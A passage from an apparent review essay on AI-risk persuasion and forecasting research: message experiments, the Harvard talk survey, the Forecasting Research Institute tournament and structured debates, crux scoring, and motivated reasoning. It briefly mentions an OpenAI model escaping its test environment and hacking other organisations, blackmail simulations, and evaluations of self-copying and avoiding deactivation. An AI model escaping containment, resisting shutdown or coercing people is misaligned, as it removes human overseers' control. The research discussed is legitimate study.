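The choice of words made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The warnings lowered readers' rating of AI's impact on society by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The evidence for the first drop is overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data are that many times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none. The Bayes factor for the second drop was 37.

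People who read the warnings ended up between 0.15 and 0.61 points more worried about losing control of AI than people who read the neutral packets. Agreement that humans might lose control fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 among readers of the warnings, which Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive, and by 0.29 to 0.75 among readers of the neutral packets. Agreement fell because participants judged fairly mild statements before the reading, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off.

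That comparison is better than the one Hou and colleagues made, which only measured how far readers of the warnings moved from their own earlier answers. It also makes the other two effects larger, at about half a point each, because readers of neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI and about testing.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the packet worked. It might have been the reasoning, Hinton's resignation or the blackmail. It also doesn't show that human-sounding language is harmless in a warning, because Hou and colleagues varied the language only in neutral texts. They never asked people for a p(doom), so we can't convert half a point into a change in probability.

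In March 2026, Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, held an event there. Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A person who moved from the first estimate to the second would have treated the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

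There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their mean answer before the talk was about three times what AI researchers had given in the 2023 survey, though the assumption that nobody impedes the companies probably explains part of this gap. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the paper. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because the argument didn't impress them, the result overstates the argument's effect.

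Still, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, whereas AI Impacts' participants mostly lowered theirs when they saw counterarguments. This may be because Soares could reply to Kestin.

Gates held the most intensive discussions, with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed each researcher's objections. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 researchers emailed five or six months later replied, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so its release can't explain the result.

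But the email asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, not which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so a researcher who had become more sceptical should also have said yes. There was no comparison group either, and some researchers would have changed their views over half a year without an interview.

Experiments on other subjects also suggest that conversation is an effective way to persuade people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. When participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. These shifts are much larger than those AI Impacts got from a paragraph, but an AI can refute a conspiracy theory with facts about past events, and there are far fewer such facts about whether future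 AI systems will escape control. None of these studies tested the same AI-risk argument as both a text and a conversation, so they don't show how much the format matters.

### Newcomers, tools and agents

The effect at Harvard depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject. Kestin and Soares give these figures (one further person had heard nothing at all):

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean shift |
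|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts lower theirs. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger.

All the groups started with similar estimates, but afterwards people with less exposure to the subject gave higher estimates than people with more. If the more experienced people had already taken the argument into account, they were right not to count it again, but we would expect their estimates to have been higher from the start. Another possibility is that they knew more of the replies to the argument and so found the talk less impressive. Kestin and Soares lean towards this explanation, and suggest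 that experts may have given more weight to Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human goals better.

It's hard to choose between these explanations because a newcomer who attends a talk about human extinction is probably more worried than most newcomers. That alone could have hidden a difference that exists in the wider population.

In Field's survey, by contrast, people who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among experts who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

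These answers belong to the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters in Field's data. People in the tool cluster also tend to want artificial general intelligence soon. People in the agent cluster expect AI to have drives toward self-preservation, favour more caution, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

People who are more familiar with instrumental convergence are somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The few safety researchers in the sample may produce a good part of even that, since they both know the terms and worry about the risks. This is weak support for Field's conclusion that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

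Knowledge of instrumental convergence is also less rare than Field's abstract implies. The 21% in the abstract is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, and roughly another 16% knew a little about it.

The clusters may still help explain why a given argument fails. Someone who thinks of AI as software that does what its user asks will reject the claim that a system could resist shutdown, and so won't get as far as the reasoning about power and resources. More evidence about how capable AI is becoming won't help much, because they can accept that AI is very capable and still see it as a tool. Evidence about whether systems pursue goals that nobody gave them would be more useful. The blackmail simulations in Hou and colleagues' packet are roughly this kind of evidence, although nobody has tested whether they work better than arguments on people who see AI as a tool.

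People also seem to need to believe that AI could reach human-level generality before they worry about the risk. Gates found that researchers who thought it never would were rarely concerned. But neither a researcher's forecast of when such systems would arrive nor her initial sympathy for the arguments predicted whether she would report a lasting effect months later. The best predictor was whether she had said during the interview that she had changed her mind (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people).

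### Extinction, jobs and children

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common criticism of existential warnings, that they distract the public from harms AI already causes. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with opening text about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and their study of AI-risk messages is by far the largest covered here.

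The existential headlines had a modest effect, about what one would expect from a few lines of text. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best support for the distraction theory, but the result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

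So a single exposure to existential warnings probably doesn't make individuals care less about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this answers only part of the criticism, because the warnings might still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a ministry with one AI bill to draft or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to prioritize.

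People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly reports that, in a test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to record their reactions as they followed messages about AI. The story that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophe.

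Advocates could easily misread these tests. A message about jobs may mobilise people without changing their p(doom), and what they then support may have little to do with extinction. That may not matter to a campaign for general safety rules. But the tests are weak evidence of whether people find the argument for existential risk convincing, because a person can accept that argument completely and still care more about her children's school.

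The Engagious story might do both, since the incident in the middle connects present harms to loss of control. But focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction on a dial doesn't show that someone has changed their mind. An experiment could test this by giving some people the whole story and others only its last part, then asking both groups for their p(doom).

### What the answers measure

Ratings of how "compelling" an argument is are a poor measure of persuasion, as AI Impacts' decoy shows. Some participants may reasonably have rated it highly because they thought it a good argument that AI will change music. Others may have rated how clear it was or whether they agreed with it. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. Field's experts likewise preferred Russell's excerpt, but those who read it did not change their minds detectably more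 than those who read the other texts.

Asking for a probability twice avoids this problem but has others. In AI Impacts' polls, people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because the same number is hard to hit twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons covered ranges below 5%, which may have made such answers seem more acceptable. If the form of the question can matter this much, a shift of one or two points is hard to interpret.

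Averaging changes in percentage points also gives little weight to shifts at low probabilities. Someone who goes from 1% to 3% roughly triples their odds but adds only 2 points to the total, while someone who goes from 50% to 60% multiplies their odds by 1.5 and adds 10. The first change would not register in Kestin and Soares's survey, because the lowest range covered everything under 5%. A change from 39% to 41% would count as a rise of 20 points, because Kestin and Soares scored each range by its midpoint. Their method therefore works better for an audience that starts near 50% than it would for sceptics.

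People may also change their answers to please the researcher. A person who gives an estimate, reads a warning and faces the same question again can guess which answer the researcher hopes to see. Anonymity, which Kestin and Soares provided, helps a little. Comparing separate groups and asking each person only once, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their main comparison, also helps because nobody has an earlier answer to revise.

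The sizes of the reported effects fit this worry. In *AI X-risk in the news*, people rated their concern about existential risk from AI on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a news item. With an item from The Economist, the median rose by more than 2.5 points, or over a quarter of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved people's ratings by about a fifteenth of the scale used in their study. *AI X-risk in the news* suggests that trust in the outlet may explain the large rise, and a full item should also have a larger effect than a few headlines. But some of the difference probably comes from asking the same people twice.

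AI Impacts' decoy, a text about music, could in principle measure this pressure, since participants received it with the same introduction as the real arguments. Any rise in p(doom) after reading it must come from noise, the wish to please, or thinking about the subject for another minute. About 45 people read the decoy, too few to measure the effect reliably, but a larger study could easily include one.

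The studies also differ in whether anyone checked for lasting effects or looked at what people did:

| Study | Comparison group | Follow-up | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts polls | Readers of the music argument | None | None |
| Field | Readers of the WIRED article | None | None |
| Kestin and Soares | None | None | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Readers of neutral texts | None | None |
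| Hoes and Gilardi | People who saw no headlines | None | Signing a petition, with no result in the main text |
| *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* | None | 5–6 months | New actions at work, by the researchers' own account |

Nobody has followed up with the Harvard audience, which matters because persuasion usually fades. If the rise at Harvard faded as much as the AI systems' effect on opinions about British policy, about 1 of its 6.4 points would remain. More might remain if people were persuaded by a new argument, which they can remember, rather than by a good speaker's delivery.

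There is little evidence on behaviour besides Gates's interviews. Of the researchers who replied, 15% said the interview had led them to take some new action in their work. Strangely, none of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Perhaps they had only modest actions in mind, such as reading a paper or raising the subject with a student. Either way, the interest researchers expressed was a poor guide to who would later report taking action.

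## Why do informed people still disagree after months of debate?

A short talk or a page of text doesn't change most people's estimates of AI risk. In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, the two sides finished months of reading and debate almost as far apart as they had started, even though participants were paid and had time and good reason to listen. They mostly understood each other's arguments, but they disagreed about how soon AI will become dangerous and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning about something that has never happened.

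### A tournament that paid for persuasion

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages from June to October 2022. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events, for explanations that persuaded other participants and improved their forecasts, and for correct guesses about what the others would say.

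"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the tournament's medians for AI:

| | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

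Experts gave every danger a higher probability than superforecasters did, but the gap was widest for AI, and it barely closed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and they mostly didn't.

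The debate may have lacked depth. In a post about the tournament on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. He would have preferred to focus on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers had participants try to persuade each other on 59 questions. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for this kind of debate.

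The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas or unusually conscientious.

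Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in participants' views is easier to explain if they were engaged in motivated reasoning than if they were weighing evidence methodically. People may look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. As support, the researchers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

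This pattern also has a more innocent explanation, which doesn't rule out the other. Someone who accepts the argument for AI risk expects systems to become dangerous only once they are very capable, so her near-term forecasts should look ordinary and her long-term ones alarming. The overestimates could come from spending time among people who agree with her.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

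The second study, run in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the matter. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. The institute designed the study partly to answer critics who thought the tournament's participants hadn't engaged properly.

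The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. For the concerned side, the institute wanted eleven people it expected to put the chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Everyone received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week.

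The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them attended three sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

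They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The likelihood ratio needed to move the median sceptic's estimate to the median concerned participant's fell from the 333 calculated earlier to about 208. The debate achieved less than that drop suggests. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which doesn't count as a catastrophe under the definition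 if enough people survive. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which looks more like a response to an argument, and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another's rose only because the original answer contained a typing error.

The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, which made them less likely to change their minds, and the sceptics had already been through one four-month tournament without being persuaded. A mixed group of informed people, many of them undecided, might have changed their views more. Other projects of this kind have also ended without a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations, and the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, with neither side clearly winning.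 All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample leaves out collaborations that broke down.

The two sides also disagreed less about how worrying a given level of risk would be than about how high the risk was. One of the eleven sceptics wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high.

### Could they state each other's case?

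Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. To test this, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those the other group gave for that view.

The two groups' lists of arguments matched well. Sceptics argued that many unprecedented things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing every human is hard, and that theory deserves limited weight without real cases. The concerned participants attributed much the same arguments to them. As arguments for concern, both groups listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on companies to hurry. The main mismatch was that sceptics were much more likely to name precaution, the idea that a danger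 this large calls for care even if it is improbable. Someone can accept precaution as a reason to act without raising her p(doom).

This is decent evidence that ignorance of the other side's case wasn't the main problem, but people can summarise an argument without seeing what makes it convincing. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the others misunderstood them or got facts wrong.

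Ezra Karger, who co-led both studies, went further in *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He rejected the explanation and said he saw no evidence that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours. He is right that there is no such evidence, but the study couldn't have shown whether they would.

### Scoring a crux

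Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name an event that would bring them closer to agreement once they knew whether it had happened. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Almost all of these questions resolve by 2030.

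For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. The researchers worked out what each person's p(doom) should be if it didn't. They then calculated the value of information, which measures how much one person expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens, and the value of discrimination, which measures how much finding out should narrow the disagreement between two people.

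The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: devise effective ways to copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the score for one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

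| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| p(doom) if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| p(doom) if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers combine Blake's and Yael's chances by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap in percentage points is then:

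(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points.

That is about 1 point less than the current gap, a reduction of just under 5%. The official score is 5.35% because Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The figure is so small partly because people can't expect their own estimates to change on average. If Yael expected the evidence of the next few years to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it today. She gives the discovery a 31.5% chance, and weighting her two possible future estimates by that chance gives an average of 22.9%, the same as her current estimate. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the discovery is less likely than she does, so their combined probability of 22.2% gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her.

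A powerful crux therefore needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree that it would matter enormously. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice's p(doom) is 1% and Bob's is 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Either way, they would end up almost completely in agreement. None of the real questions came close to resolving that much disagreement.

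Arithmetic also limits how large a change sceptics can expect. Someone at 0.1% can't give herself more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% without contradicting herself. The median sceptic would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the three abilities, but she gave that finding only a 1% chance. Sceptics would respond strongly to this evidence but don't expect to see it, so a low score doesn't show that they would ignore it.

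Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where nobody has found these abilities by the end of 2030. The median concerned participant would then go from 25% to about 23%. Concerned participants disagreed about what finding the abilities would mean. Some would take it as a sign that danger was coming sooner, while others would be slightly reassured that the evaluators were good enough to catch them.

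The answer to this crux is yes only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities, so an incident like the one described earlier, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, doesn't settle it by itself. Sceptics who said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory should still give such an incident some weight.

### Whose change of mind would count?

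Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year up to 2030, that the government had required testing of AI systems, or that AI had become a partisan issue.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each side was about people like themselves. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their p(doom). For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each side may have been deferring to its own group, or may have reasoned, more sensibly, that if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, those people have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation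 is more likely.

The two sides trust different people, so new information can push their estimates further apart. A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%. She would go down to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely result was that Riley would become more worried and the gap would widen. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates.

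The same happened with a hypothetical solution to the alignment problem, endorsed by experts the concerned side had chosen. It would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%.

The two groups also disagreed about explosive economic growth. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the sceptics gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. For the median pair, finding out whether this happened would widen the gap between their estimates of AI risk. If it did happen, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. People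 who argue about whether AI will transform the economy may assume that the answer will show how dangerous AI is, but these participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a good or bad sign.

So differing expectations about events up to 2030 explain only a small part of the disagreement, at least on the questions participants were asked. Nobody asked them what they would believe if several surprising events happened together. If AI systems evaded shutdown, wrote their own successors and caused a series of fatal accidents, the groups' views might move much closer than they would after any one of those events.

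### The next thousand years

The disagreement looks quite different over a longer period. Following a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. They included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, whether through misuse, accident or the AI's own goals. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

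| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The totals and the periods are separate medians, so the columns needn't add up.)

The sceptics also worry about AI, but they spread their worry over many centuries, while the concerned worry almost entirely about this one. Both groups expect AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450.

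The sceptics expected a delay of centuries for several reasons. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as with self-driving cars. They thought robots would lag behind software, and that a system without physical abilities would find it hard to seize resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

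The two groups agree less than the figures of 30% and 40% suggest, because they are counting different outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would do so unintentionally, so nearly all of their 7.6% must be for outcomes that humanity would survive. The concerned group gave 12% and 3%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group to a large fall in human wellbeing through misuse of AI, at 4% against 2%.

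The two groups still disagree about this century when disaster is defined more broadly than extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other group. Sceptics' doubts that AI could hunt down the last survivors on remote islands therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest of the disagreement is about whether AI will have both the power and a reason to kill billions of people within a few decades.

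Karger counts different long-term expectations among the explanations with significant evidence behind them, and the gap between the dates of 2045 and 2450 makes that hard to dispute. But this doesn't explain why people who know the same arguments expect dates centuries apart.

### Trust in long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the two sides have different worldviews, which shape what they believe about AI and much else. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different comparisons. Sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes, which makes the extinction of a widespread and resourceful species within a few decades very unlikely. The concerned group began with the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both comparisons draw on real history, and nobody has a rule for deciding which one advanced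 AI resembles more.

Sceptics and the concerned also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Sceptics tended to think such arguments were a poor guide to the future and wanted real examples. One of the concerned gave a fair summary of this view, writing that arguments with vague concepts and no direct evidence at any step "are often wrong". That is probably true of such arguments as a class, and the same reasoning leads some people to distrust any clever argument in a field they can't check.

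Counting steps doesn't clearly favour the sceptics, because either side can make the outcome the other expects look improbable by splitting it into more steps. The sceptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong, so multiplying the probabilities gives a small number. One of the concerned participants replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", because people must solve a hard technical problem, persuade every leading company to use the solution, and keep doing so. If there are five such requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is only 33%. Multiplying helps only when the steps are real requirements that no other route could bypass, and the participants disagreed about whether they were.

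People in the tournament who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which offers some support for a general difference in outlook. Karger suggests that this pattern could come from an underlying belief about how fragile the world is. It could also come from a habit of using larger numbers. In a survey of the public for the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, confirmed that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. If the format of a question can change answers that much, part of the gap between 0.1% and 25% may reflect how people turn a feeling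 of "very unlikely" into a number.

The worldview explanation fits the results best, but it is the hardest to test. The groups reacted differently to the same evidence, and "worldview" is partly a name for that difference. A proper test would measure people's trust in theoretical arguments on an unrelated subject, then check whether that trust predicts their p(doom).

### Who has been right so far?

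The tournament included questions with near dates so that researchers could later see whose judgement had been better. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

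On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
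| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. All four have the same cause, the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models. The combined odds in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress are therefore probably much closer to those from a single question than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

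By contrast, both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may expect quick progress in their own fields, which would explain why their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

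These results should lower trust in the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is moving. That matters for long-range risk because much of the sceptics' case depends on timing. If AI takes over important work decades earlier than they expect, some of the harm they place after 2100 could come before then. But most of the superforecasters' doubt about extinction seems to come from something other than timing. In a survey after the tournament, their median forecast of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, which would presumably also rise under the same assumption. Benchmarks can show that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI capability, but not whether capable systems will have dangerous goals or whether people will stop them.

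People's short-term forecasting records also don't tell us whom to believe about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. No one, including the experts, has a comparable record on forecasts over eighty years.

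A reader might reasonably respond by moving part of the way towards the other side, as Alexander did when the tournament results came out. He reluctantly lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33%, well above both groups' estimates, to between 20% and 25%. In odds, that is a larger shift than the median concerned participant made in eight weeks of debate, and it came more from learning what other careful people believed than from any new argument. He didn't go further because the objections he had heard from sceptics, such as the claim that AI can't understand causality, seemed weak to him.

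More recent forecasts from the institute are closer together. In the 2026 panel described earlier, the medians for a catastrophe were 5% for experts and 2.4% for superforecasters, compared with 12% and 2.13% in the tournament. The panel drew on different people, and the tournament's experts had unusually strong ties to effective altruism, so the drop in the expert median doesn't show that experts became less worried. The superforecasters' median has hardly changed, although AI progressed faster than they predicted in the four years between the two.

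Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, as does a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does affirm it, that would be further evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but we would learn very little if he doesn't, because both groups expected that.

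## How does motivated reasoning distort judgement of AI risk?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. Karger and colleagues suspected that it kept the two sides in their tournament from agreeing, and people in the AI dispute often accuse their opponents of it. Experiments with lawsuits show that taking a side can change a person's beliefs within an hour. It is much less clear that a wish causes this change, and there is hardly any direct evidence about AI.

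### How a wish affects a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposes that someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to justify it in a way that would convince a neutral observer, and accepts it only if she succeeds. Her wish influences which memories, facts and rules of thumb she looks for. She may reason sensibly from the ones she finds, so she feels objective and doesn't notice that a different wish would have led her to different ones.

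For example, an engineer who hopes her company's models are safe may correctly remember the faults that testers caught before release, while a campaigner who has warned about those models for years may correctly remember the faults that testers missed.

Kunda reviews experiments in which people listed more memories that fitted how they wanted to see themselves, and came up with those memories faster. People also relied more on sound statistical rules, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones, when the rules helped them reach the answer they wanted. Kunda concedes that nobody can observe a memory search directly and that the case for her mechanism is "by no means ironclad".

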